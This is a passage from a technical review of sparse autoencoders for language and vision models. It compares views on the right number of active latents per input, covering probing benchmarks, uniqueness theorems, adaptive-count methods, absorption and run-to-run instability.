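The right average also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the researchers gave the 50-feature model a dictionary of only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an average count of 7.6, the mean for the 25 most common features, rather than at 11. Even at 7.6, hedging kept the latents from being fully correct. If language models have more features than any dictionary has latents, as Chanin and colleagues think almost certain, then 200 is at best the right count for the features that a dictionary of 32,768 latents can hold, and the model's own count would be higher.

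A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many features of decreasing importance. The reply was that only a small number would "hopefully" be active on any input. If many are active, the right count could keep rising with dictionary size.

### How far to trust sparse probing

Apart from the latents' own geometry, sparse probing is the only evidence from language models that 200 is a good count. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how well sparse probing and other benchmarks measure dictionary quality. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. Repeating it with different random seeds hardly changed the scores, so when the probe uses five latents, a difference of 0.008 in accuracy is unlikely to be noise.

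The benchmark uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions in a public Gemma dictionary, the accuracy stayed at 0.881. c_dec uses only the decoder, so the two measures depend on different parts of the dictionary, which slightly supports the third view.

Other researchers doubt that sparse probing measures learned features at all. Chanin reports that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained dictionaries on this test. In Chanin's own check, randomising the weights lowered accuracy from 0.881 to 0.745. The two results could both be right if the random baselines were built differently, but they make the probing score harder to interpret.

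A high score also does not require latents to be active at the right times. The classifier can use a different threshold for each latent, which can filter out weak activations on inputs where the feature is absent. A dictionary with too high a count could therefore still score well.

Chanin examined this with *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 planted features, a true mean count of 34, and a hierarchy in which some features can appear only if others do. He trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents, using five methods and counts from 15 to 45, and measured their quality in two ways:

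- Direction recovery is the average cosine between each latent and the true feature matched to it. It rose gently with the count or levelled off.
- Firing accuracy is the F1 score, which is high only if a latent is usually active when its feature is present and rarely active otherwise. For four of the five methods it fell steadily as the count rose. For the fifth, it was highest at a count of about 25 to 30.

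The right count for the 4,096 most common features should be somewhat below 34, but the two measures do not agree on any such value. A higher count detects more of the cases where a feature is present but also produces more false alarms. No count made the dictionary fully correct in this more realistic setting. The best F1 score in *SynthSAEBench* was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations with the true labels.

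Sparse probing followed direction recovery more closely than firing accuracy. For questions about single features, using 16 latents, its rank correlation was 0.49 with direction recovery and −0.22 with firing accuracy. The peak near 200 in Gemma and Llama may therefore be the count at which latents point in the most useful directions, while a lower count might make them more accurate detectors.

An independent toy experiment also suggests that a dictionary can recover the correct directions without using the exact count. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Each feature was present 5 percent of the time, so an average input contained about one. A TopK dictionary with four active latents still recovered all 22 directions in every run. Recovery worsened at higher counts, as the third view predicts.

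### When an activation has only one sparse code

The third view assumes that each activation has a correct code to recover. If two different sets of latents reconstruct an activation equally well, we cannot determine from the activation alone which features are present. Signal-processing researchers have worked out when this can happen for a known dictionary. The key quantity is the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them cancels to zero).

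Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that if an activation has an exact code with fewer than spark/2 active latents, every other exact code for it has more than spark/2. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give a short proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Take two different exact codes for the same activation and subtract one from the other. The latents' directions, multiplied by the resulting weights, sum to zero, so the number of non-zero weights must be at least the spark. The two codes together therefore have at least that many active latents, and if one has fewer than half that number, the other must have more than half.

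For a small example, suppose an image model has separate directions for red, blue, circle and square. A dictionary has four latents, "red circle", "blue square", "red square" and "blue circle", and each direction is the sum of a colour and a shape. Any three of these directions are independent, but

red circle + blue square = red square + blue circle

because each side contains both colours and both shapes once. The spark is therefore 4, and the theorem guarantees a unique code only when one latent is active. A picture of a red circle and a blue square gives the same activation as a picture of a red square and a blue circle. Both codes have two active latents, so we can recover the count here, but not the features.

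Random directions in n dimensions have a spark of n + 1. If the directions in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions were random, exact codes with up to 1,152 active latents would be unique, and that limit is well above 200. But trained dictionaries are not random, and finding the spark of one means searching through an enormous number of subsets of its directions.

A simpler test uses the largest overlap between any two directions, μ. If a weighted sum of p directions is zero, the other p − 1 must together cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So p is at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents. For 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ is about 0.125, which guarantees uniqueness only up to four active latents. If two latents have a cosine of 0.97, as in some Gemma dictionaries,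 uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with one active latent. Codes with 200 active latents may still be unique even though they fail this test.

These results also assume exact reconstruction. For noisy data, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) showed in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that stable recovery is possible if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

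In practice, the dictionary is unknown too. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, give conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest codes is unique. Some of its directions can be recoverable even if the researcher overestimates its size. But training may not find this dictionary. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) tested dictionary learning on artificial data that met a spark condition. The average correlation between learned and true latents was about 0.86 with one active latent per input, and it fell markedly as the number of active latents grew.

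The uniqueness theorem applies to each activation separately. A model that averages 200 features per token could use 50 on one token and 500 on another. A dictionary with the right average could still use the wrong number on both.

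## Fourth view: each input should set its own count

On the fourth view, the count should depend on the input, because some inputs contain much more than others. Even a well-chosen average count can therefore be wrong for most inputs. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a picture of a flying eagle with one of "a happy man in sunglasses showing his lobsters". A dictionary that uses 50 latents on each picture may have to include some that match nothing in the eagle picture, and may still leave out the man's sunglasses.

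BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the count vary by input, but the count is just the number of scores that pass a threshold. Stępień and colleagues object that several high scores can reflect redundant latents or noise, so counting them doesn't measure how much an input contains. Several newer methods use a separate rule to set the count.

### Predicting how many latents an input needs

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2026) first had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, based on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then fitted a *linear probe*, which predicts the rating from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation at the passage's last token. Across eight language models, the correlation between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.85.

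A formula turns the predicted score c into a count:

k = 20 + 300/(1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

A complexity score of 0 gives 34 latents, a score of 5 gives 170 and a score of 10 gives 306. The dictionary then keeps the k largest scores, as in TopK. For example, a list of French job titles had a predicted complexity of 3.2 and used 95 latents, and a passage full of mathematical notation had one of 8.9 and used 294.

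Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other methods, including TopK and BatchTopK. At equal mean counts, AdaptiveK had the lowest reconstruction error on all eight models. The varying count may not have caused the improvement. AdaptiveK also adds an L1 penalty to TopK, and its training lasted only about 122 steps, because each passage supplied a single activation.

A test of the formula's steepness also suggests that the variation matters little. Counts on Gemma-2-2B ranged from 143 to 225 with a shallow curve and from 58 to 315 with a steep one, but performance changed by less than 1 percent. If the main benefit came from matching the count to the input, we would expect the wider range to change performance more. A more direct test would shuffle the counts between inputs at random and measure how much worse the reconstructions become.

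The method also doesn't remove the need to choose a count, because Yao and colleagues set the limits of 20 and 320 by hand. Raising the upper limit to 640 increased the variance explained from 74 to 79 percent, much as raising k does in an ordinary dictionary.

These limits largely determine the average. It was about 215 for all eight models, although the largest had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, because every probe predicts the same ratings of the same texts. This is close to the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for Gemma and Llama, but it does not support their figure, because the same scores would give an average of more than 400 if the upper limit were 640.

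SoftSAE needs no ratings. A small network, trained together with the dictionary, takes the activation and outputs a count between zero and a ceiling. In ordinary TopK, k changes in whole steps, which gives this network no gradient to learn from. For most of training, SoftSAE instead uses a *soft top-k*, which gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to the predicted count, which can be a fraction such as 37.4. Because the dictionary could store information in latents with tiny weights, SoftSAE freezes the small network and switches to ordinary TopK for the last phase of training.

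Training on reconstruction error alone would push the predicted count towards the ceiling, so the loss includes a penalty that grows as the average count approaches and exceeds a budget. The researcher sets both the budget, as in BatchTopK, and the ceiling, which Stępień and colleagues fixed at twice the budget.

The table gives some of their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A *Matryoshka* dictionary consists of nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Absorption* measures how often a latent for a general concept stays off on an input because a more specific latent covers the concept, so lower is better.

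| Method | Target count | Mean active count | Variance explained | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80 | 80.0 | 88.2% | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 80 | 75.6 | 88.2% | 0.116 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 75.0 | 86.9% | 0.015 |
| SoftSAE | 80 | 74.4 | 87.4% | 0.093 |
| TopK | 320 | 320.0 | 92.7% | 0.048 |
| BatchTopK | 320 | 302.3 | 92.8% | 0.072 |
| Matryoshka | 320 | 297.3 | 91.4% | 0.110 |
| SoftSAE | 320 | 302.4 | 92.0% | 0.029 |

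BatchTopK is the fairest comparison for SoftSAE because its count also varies. SoftSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK at almost the same mean count, so a dedicated network did not allocate latents better than a simple threshold, at least for reconstruction. But SoftSAE had less absorption than BatchTopK at all five targets tested. SoftSAE took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the other methods.

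The predicted counts for photographs look sensible. Pictures with text or several objects got high counts, while pictures of a single object on a plain background, often a bird, got low ones. But nobody knows the true count for these photographs, so the pattern cannot confirm the paper's claim that SoftSAE selects the right number of features.

### Counts from scores and lengths

Wang, Zhang and colleagues do without a target count. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, their paper for the CVPR 2026 conference, they build a dictionary from *attention*, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different places. The encoder scores how well each concept vector matches the activation, and the decoder adds up the concept vectors using weights based on those scores. If sᵢ is the score of latent i, its weight is

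aᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

The *sparsemax* rule sets the threshold τ so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 give a threshold of 1, so only the first latent is active. Scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a threshold of about 0.57, so three latents are active. The count is therefore higher when several scores are similar than when one dominates.

The count also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the second set of scores by five would leave only two latents active, while halving them would make all four active. Training can change this scale, so the count reflects the scale the dictionary has learned as well as the content of the input.

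On ImageNet photographs, the sparsemax dictionary used 24 latents on average. Wang and colleagues then retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k at 24 instead of 32 and measured how well a classifier could recognise food from the reconstructions, in five tests that used between one latent and the whole dictionary. BatchTopK improved in all five tests and TopK in three, but TopK's accuracy with the whole dictionary fell from 55 to 48 percent. The experiment tried only two values of k, so it can't show that 24 is best. It also turns the sparsemax average into a fixed setting, which the fourth view was meant to replace.

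On GPT-2 small, a sparsemax dictionary of 12,288 latents had a normalised error of 0.004, compared with 0.010 for TopK with k at 32. The comparison does not include how many latents sparsemax used on text, so its lower error may reflect a higher count. Doubling the dictionary size raised the errors to 0.039 and 0.055 respectively. A larger dictionary should not be that much worse, so these dictionaries may not have trained properly.

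Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the length of the activation instead. If the latents' directions have length one and are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖x‖² = a₁² + a₂² + … + aₘ²

Their method, *Approximate Feature Activation*, adds latents from strongest to weakest until their combined length is as close as possible to the activation's. For an activation of length 3 and scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0.5, it keeps the first three latents, because 2² + 2² + 1² = 3².

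Real directions overlap, so the two lengths match only approximately. Lee and colleagues prove that if no two directions overlap by more than ε, the squared lengths differ by at most ε(m − 1) times the squared length of the code, where m is the number of latents. Their GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 latents, so this bound is below 100 percent of the code's squared length only if ε is less than about 0.00008. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a close match, though the approximation may still work reasonably well because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

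Even a perfect match in length would leave the number of active features undetermined. A squared length of 100 could come from one feature of strength 10, four of strength 5 or a hundred of strength 1. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared length approximates the number of active features when every strength is either 0 or 1.

In the experiments, the method used far more latents per input than most dictionaries do. On layer 6 of GPT-2 it used about 2,037, well over twice the number of dimensions in the layer's activations. Its error was almost the same as that of a BatchTopK dictionary that used 1,024. Reconstruction is easy with so many latents, and neither dictionary gives a description that a person could read.

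The count also depended on a new setting, the weight of a training penalty on the difference between the two lengths. The count was 2,037 at a weight of 1/32, 1,110 at 1/64, and 315 at 1/128. The error at 315 latents was twice that of a TopK dictionary with 32. The researcher has to tune this weight, although the paper says the method removes the need to tune k.

### Matching the dimension of a manifold

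To test whether a method finds the right count, researchers need data for which they already know it. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the right count geometrically. It assumes that data lie on *manifolds*, which are smooth surfaces of any dimension. A sheet of paper is roughly a two-dimensional manifold, even if it is bent or sits in a space with many more dimensions. The *intrinsic dimension* of data near a point is the number of independent directions in which the data vary there, which is two for the sheet. In this view, an input's count should equal the dimension of the manifold it lies on.

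The VAEase method modifies the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent a mean and a standard deviation, then uses them to draw a random value. When a latent is not needed for an input, training pushes its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so its value is pure noise. The decoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder has to ignore that latent to keep the noise out of the reconstruction, and it then ignores the latent on *every* input. The same latents therefore tend to be active for all the data.

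VAEase multiplies each latent's random value by one minus its standard deviation. This replaces the noise from a latent with a standard deviation of 1 with zero, and leaves the value of a latent with a standard deviation near 0 almost unchanged. The decoder then doesn't have to ignore a latent on every input, so different inputs can use different latents. A latent counts as active on an input if its standard deviation for that input is close to 0.

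Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase reconstructs the data almost perfectly and that, on almost every input, the number of active latents equals the dimension of the input's manifold. The theorem has several conditions:

- The data lie exactly on a finite number of manifolds, each of which can be flattened smoothly without tearing.
- The data do not concentrate on a lower-dimensional part of any manifold.
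- There are at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the manifolds added together.
- The encoder and decoder do not change arbitrarily fast as their inputs change.
- Training finds the best possible solution, with the decoder's noise shrinking to zero.

The last condition is hard to guarantee, though Lu and colleagues show that, in a simplified case, VAEase has a single minimum while a comparable SAE can have exponentially many.

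They tested the theorem on artificial data made from three flat surfaces in 40 dimensions and four curved surfaces in 100 dimensions.

| Method | Three flat surfaces | Four curved surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

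Lu and colleagues set k to the correct value of 4, and TopK did use at most four latents for each input on the flat surfaces. But different inputs on the same surface used different latents. The numbers in the table come from averaging each latent's activity over a whole surface, so they count every latent that matters somewhere on it. This makes the comparison harsh on TopK, whose count for each input was about right.

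A more realistic test used images of handwritten digits generated by a network whose only input was 16 random numbers, so the images could vary along at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9 dimensions, while two methods based on diffusion models estimated 106 and 170.

On activations from a Pythia language model, where the true dimension is unknown, VAEase used 22.5 latents on average, compared with 30 for TopK, and had a lower error. Lu and colleagues did not examine whether people could interpret these latents. If people can't, the low count is of little use to someone who wants to read an activation concept by concept.

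### Counts that grow along a text

In language, the count may depend on a token's position in the text as well as on the token itself. Lubana and colleagues took activations at the same position in many texts and estimated their intrinsic dimension, which they use to approximate the number of concepts. The dimension rose steadily with position in both language models they tested, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics do not change over time. They also found that a combination of the preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80 percent of the variance in the next one. A token late in a text can carry much information about what came before it, which would explain both results.

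The priors implied by standard SAEs do not allow for such a rise. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can still use more latents on later tokens, but TopK cannot.

Lubana and colleagues prove that when the budget is below the intrinsic dimension, the dictionary fails by using different sets of latents for points that are very close together. Suppose the activations near some point vary in m directions but the dictionary can use only K latents at a time, with K smaller than m. One fixed set of K latents can follow changes in only K directions, so the dictionary has to switch sets between nearby points to keep the error low everywhere. With a two-dimensional sheet and a budget of one latent, for example, each latent covers only a line, so covering the sheet takes many latents, and neighbouring points fall on different lines.

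On this view, too low a count spreads one smooth structure over many latents, rather than mixing several features into one latent as on the third view. A researcher may then see the active latents change suddenly when the model's state has barely changed. The proof applies only if the reconstruction error is low. Real dictionaries often leave a fifth of the variance unexplained, so they may instead leave out some of the directions.

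The proposed remedy is *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from the earlier tokens, and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK dictionary describes the rest, the new information at that token. On web text, the method explained 79 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part changed slowly and followed the events of a story, while the codes of standard SAEs mostly reflected quick changes from one token to the next.

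This separates old information from new, but it doesn't provide a count that grows with the text. The number of active latents is unlimited for the predictable part and has the usual fixed or average limit for the new part.

### Complexity, dimension and number of concepts

These methods measure different things, and none measures the number of concepts directly. The shopping list "milk, eggs, bread, soap, candles, rice, tea" is very easy to read but names seven things. The topology theorem "Every compact Hausdorff space is normal" contains only about four main concepts but would probably get a much higher complexity rating. AdaptiveK would then give more latents to the theorem than to the list.

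SoftSAE's predicted counts can also respond to visual artifacts. When Stępień and colleagues covered parts of cluttered pictures with black rectangles, the predicted count fell, but less than when they blurred or cropped the pictures. They suggest that the network partly treats the rectangles' sharp edges as information.

Intrinsic dimension can be higher or lower than the number of concepts. The table shows four invented cases. In the first three, the input contains ten features, whose directions have length one and are at right angles to each other.

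| Case | Concepts present | Intrinsic dimension | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every strength is exactly 0 or 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The ten strengths vary independently between 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 to 40 |
| The ten strengths vary between 1 and 2 but always rise and fall together | 10 | 1 | 10 to 40 |
| One concept, colour, varies in hue, saturation and brightness | 1 | 3 | Varies |

In the first case, the possible activations are isolated points. No small change leads from one to another, so the dimension is zero, but the squared length gives the correct count. In the second case, only the dimension gives the correct count. Approximate Feature Activation and VAEase therefore give the right count under opposite assumptions. The VAEase theorem excludes the first case, because it allows at most one manifold of dimension zero.

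The third case is a problem for the measurements over time. Lubana and colleagues' estimates depend on how activations vary across many texts, not on what one activation contains. If the texts become more different from one another as they go on, the estimated dimension could rise even if each token still had the same number of concepts. Concepts whose strengths always rise and fall together have the opposite effect, because they add only one dimension between them. For example, every token that activates a feature for Canada should also activate "country", and if the two strengths are closely tied, the estimate could count them as one.

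## Fifth view: there is no single count to find

On the fifth view, an input contains no definite number of concepts, because the number depends on how one divides up the content. This differs from the third and fourth views, which assume that there is a definite number.

A picture of a red square could contain one concept, "red square", or two, "red" and "square". It could also contain three, if the *binding* of a colour to a shape is a further concept. Bindings would distinguish a picture of a red circle and a blue square from one of a red square and a blue circle.

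*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) discusses the first two options for three colours and three shapes. The table adds the third, which has one binding latent for each combination.

| Vocabulary | Latents | Active for a red square | Active for a red square and a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 2 |
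| Colours, shapes and bindings | 15 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the model's activation for a red square is the "red" direction plus the "square" direction. The first two dictionaries then reconstruct it equally well, and the only reason to prefer the combinations is that they are sparser. If the model adds a separate binding direction, the six-latent dictionary can't represent it, but of the other two, one can describe the activation with one latent and the other with three.

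Data can rule out some vocabularies. If "red" and "square" vary independently in strength, a single "red square" latent can't match both, so separate latents will have lower error. But when several vocabularies fit equally well, the activations don't determine the count.

### Larger dictionaries use different concepts

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would give a definitive set of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique and complete, and its features cannot be broken down further. They tested for such a set using eight dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty.

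In *feature splitting*, a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three. Splitting alone need not change how many latents are active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one Gemma latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a small l, and only one of them has to be active on any such token. The count rises if the general latent also stays active, and falls if one new latent represents what used to take two.

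Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to separate these effects. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 were new, meaning they had no close match among the 768 latents in the smallest dictionary. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". Adding new latents lowered the error and raised the number of active latents. Other latents overlapped with existing ones, and swapping them in also lowered the error but reduced that number on average.

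| Dictionary size | Mean active count | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 latents upwards, the mean count stays between 42 and 44 because the two effects roughly cancel, and the shared penalty helps keep the totals close. Each dictionary's total is a count of different things, so the similar totals do not show that there is one true number.

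To see whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It described each latent with about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the explanations of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time.

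If each of the 42 active latents on a typical token counted as four concepts, the total would be about 170, or fewer if the latents shared parts. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein, so "Einstein" could still be a separate concept.

Latents made of shared parts also point in similar directions. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore treats a high average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour as a sign of composition. On the third view, overlap between latents suggests that the count is too low, so we can't tell from overlap alone which explanation is right.

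### A specific latent can silence a general one

When a latent for "short" is active on the token "short", a more general latent for "starts with S" often stays off, even though both describe the token. Chanin and colleagues named this *absorption*.

Their toy model shows why it happens. One feature is present on 25 percent of inputs. A second is present on 5 percent, and only when the first is. With one latent for each feature, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. In the trained dictionary, the second latent's direction instead combined both features, and the first latent was off whenever the second was on. This reconstructs the data just as well with an average of 0.25 active latents.

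In a public Gemma dictionary that averages 59 active latents, one latent detected most tokens starting with S but stayed off for "short". The latent for "short" pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Removing that latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing only the part of it outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

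Absorption is weaker evidence for the fifth view than it first seems. The experiment shows that the model represented and used "starts with S" on this token, so the dictionary missed a concept that was there. Its count is therefore wrong, which is possible only if the right count is at least partly definite.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with lower active counts. But raising the count makes latents active on tokens with the wrong first letter. In Gemma 2 2B, single latents identified first letters best at mean counts of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Both ranges are well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for the same model. Results differed from letter to letter, and Chanin and colleagues warn against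 reading an optimal count from the averages.

### Counting every level of a hierarchy

Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption by requiring each nested dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the latents found only in larger ones. The smallest has room for a "starts with S" latent but perhaps not for a "short" latent, so "starts with S" has to stay active on the word "short". Both latents should then be active in the full dictionary. Similarly, a picture of a robin could activate "animal", "bird" and "robin", and the count would depend on how many levels the dictionary includes.

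*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 20 artificial concepts, made up of 11 general concepts and 9 more specific versions of three of them. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries mixed specific concepts with their general ones. A Matryoshka dictionary kept the levels apart but made specific concepts under the same general one look like opposites. Only the paper's own method recovered the relations both between levels and within them, and it too failed when concepts at the same level were very similar.

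Their method builds on *matching pursuit*, which chooses latents one at a time:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Find the latent that best matches what is left, and repeat.

Suppose an activation contains "animal" at strength 2 and "bird" at strength 1, at right angles to each other. Matching pursuit picks "animal" first and "bird" second, so the count is two. If the dictionary also has a latent that points exactly along the combined activation, that latent scores √5 (about 2.24), which is higher than the 2 for "animal". Matching pursuit then picks it first and nothing is left, so the count is one. Matching pursuit can describe a hierarchy level by level, but its count still depends on which latents the dictionary contains.

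The procedure does make the count easier to adjust. Each extra step leaves the error the same or lower, unlike in an ordinary TopK dictionary. Costa and colleagues suggest choosing a level of accuracy instead of a count, and adding latents until the reconstruction reaches it.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If a canonical set of features exists, repeated training runs should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a latent in the other run. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. In one of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, 42 percent were shared, and about 35 percent appeared in only one of nine runs.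 Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. The overlap shrank when either the dictionary size or the number of active latents per input grew.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. These percentages give every latent equal weight, however rarely it is active.

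A stable latent was active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and an unstable one on 0.18 percent. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group gives about 38 stable and three unstable latents among the 64 active on a typical token. The other 23 or so are between stable and unstable. Differences between runs therefore affect the description of a single token less than the description of the whole dictionary.

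The unstable latents had some structure, since their directions differed between runs but lay in much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. Dictionaries recovered the plane, but their directions within it differed. These differences can change the count, because a point on one dictionary's axis needs one latent in that dictionary but may need two in a dictionary with rotated axes.

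### Latents that are active on many inputs

Some latents are active so often that they hardly seem to mark a particular concept. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied *dense latents*, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When they removed the directions of these latents from Gemma's activations and trained a new dictionary, it learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations and are not just a by-product of training the dictionary.

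In one layer-25 dictionary, dense latents add at least ten to the mean number of latents active per token. The 21 that affect the next token's first letter make up 20 percent of the dense latents, so there are about 105 in all, and each is active on more than a tenth of tokens.

Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to position in a sentence or paragraph, others to the model's uncertainty about the next token, and others to nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents. A token's position could be counted as one of its concepts because the model uses it, but a person listing what a sentence is about would leave it out.

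Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't take negative values, so a dictionary needs two of them to represent both directions along a single line. The feature may always be present, with either a positive or a negative value, which makes "active" a poor description of it.

Some pairs seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Strengthening one side of such a pair often pushed the model's continuation towards the matching topic from the same text. A judge called 4 percent of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 71 percent when the examples came from other texts. A list of active latents would give this pair one fixed label, although its meaning depends on the context.

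### Circles and other shapes

Some concepts take up more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like these in calculations such as adding days to a weekday.

When a model represents the day of the week as a circle, the number of active latents for that single concept depends on the dictionary. The circle lies in a plane, so a dictionary could cover it with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, and most points would activate two of them. It could instead have seven latents, one per day, and activate one at a time.

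Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the compact solution in five types of dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the dictionaries spread each shape over many more latents than it had dimensions, and several of these latents responded to overlapping parts of the shape. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so 1987 could count as two concepts. On artificial shapes, TopK dictionaries found compact groups best with about four active latents, while higher counts activated redundant ones. Bhalla and colleagues argue that training runs disagree partly because latents can cover a curve in many equally good ways.

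But the weekday circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations around it in small steps. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did. Moving along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted. These results make one latent per day look more natural, but we could still describe the seven states as one concept with seven values.

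### Which replies hold

A count can still be meaningful relative to a stated dictionary, as long as the dictionary stays the same. But unlike lengths in metres and feet, counts from two different dictionaries are not related by a fixed conversion factor.

Changing the dictionary can even change which of two inputs contains more concepts. With the six colour and shape latents from the table, a picture of a red square and a blue circle needs four latents, and a picture of three plain patches of red, green and blue needs three. If the nine colour-shape combinations are added to the dictionary, the first picture needs only two latents, while the second still needs three. Anyone comparing the number of concepts in two inputs therefore needs to specify the dictionary.

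Another reply is that better training could make the runs agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched the latents of separate TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. They chose each method's settings to maximise this score. Rare latents matched less well, with an average of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

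Studies disagree about which sparsity rule is most consistent. Song and colleagues got their best scores from TopK and BatchTopK. Paulo and Belrose found L1 dictionaries more consistent, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The L1 dictionary in the Gerasimov study had 81 percent stable latents at a similar active count, but it explained less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After a little more training, it was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance.

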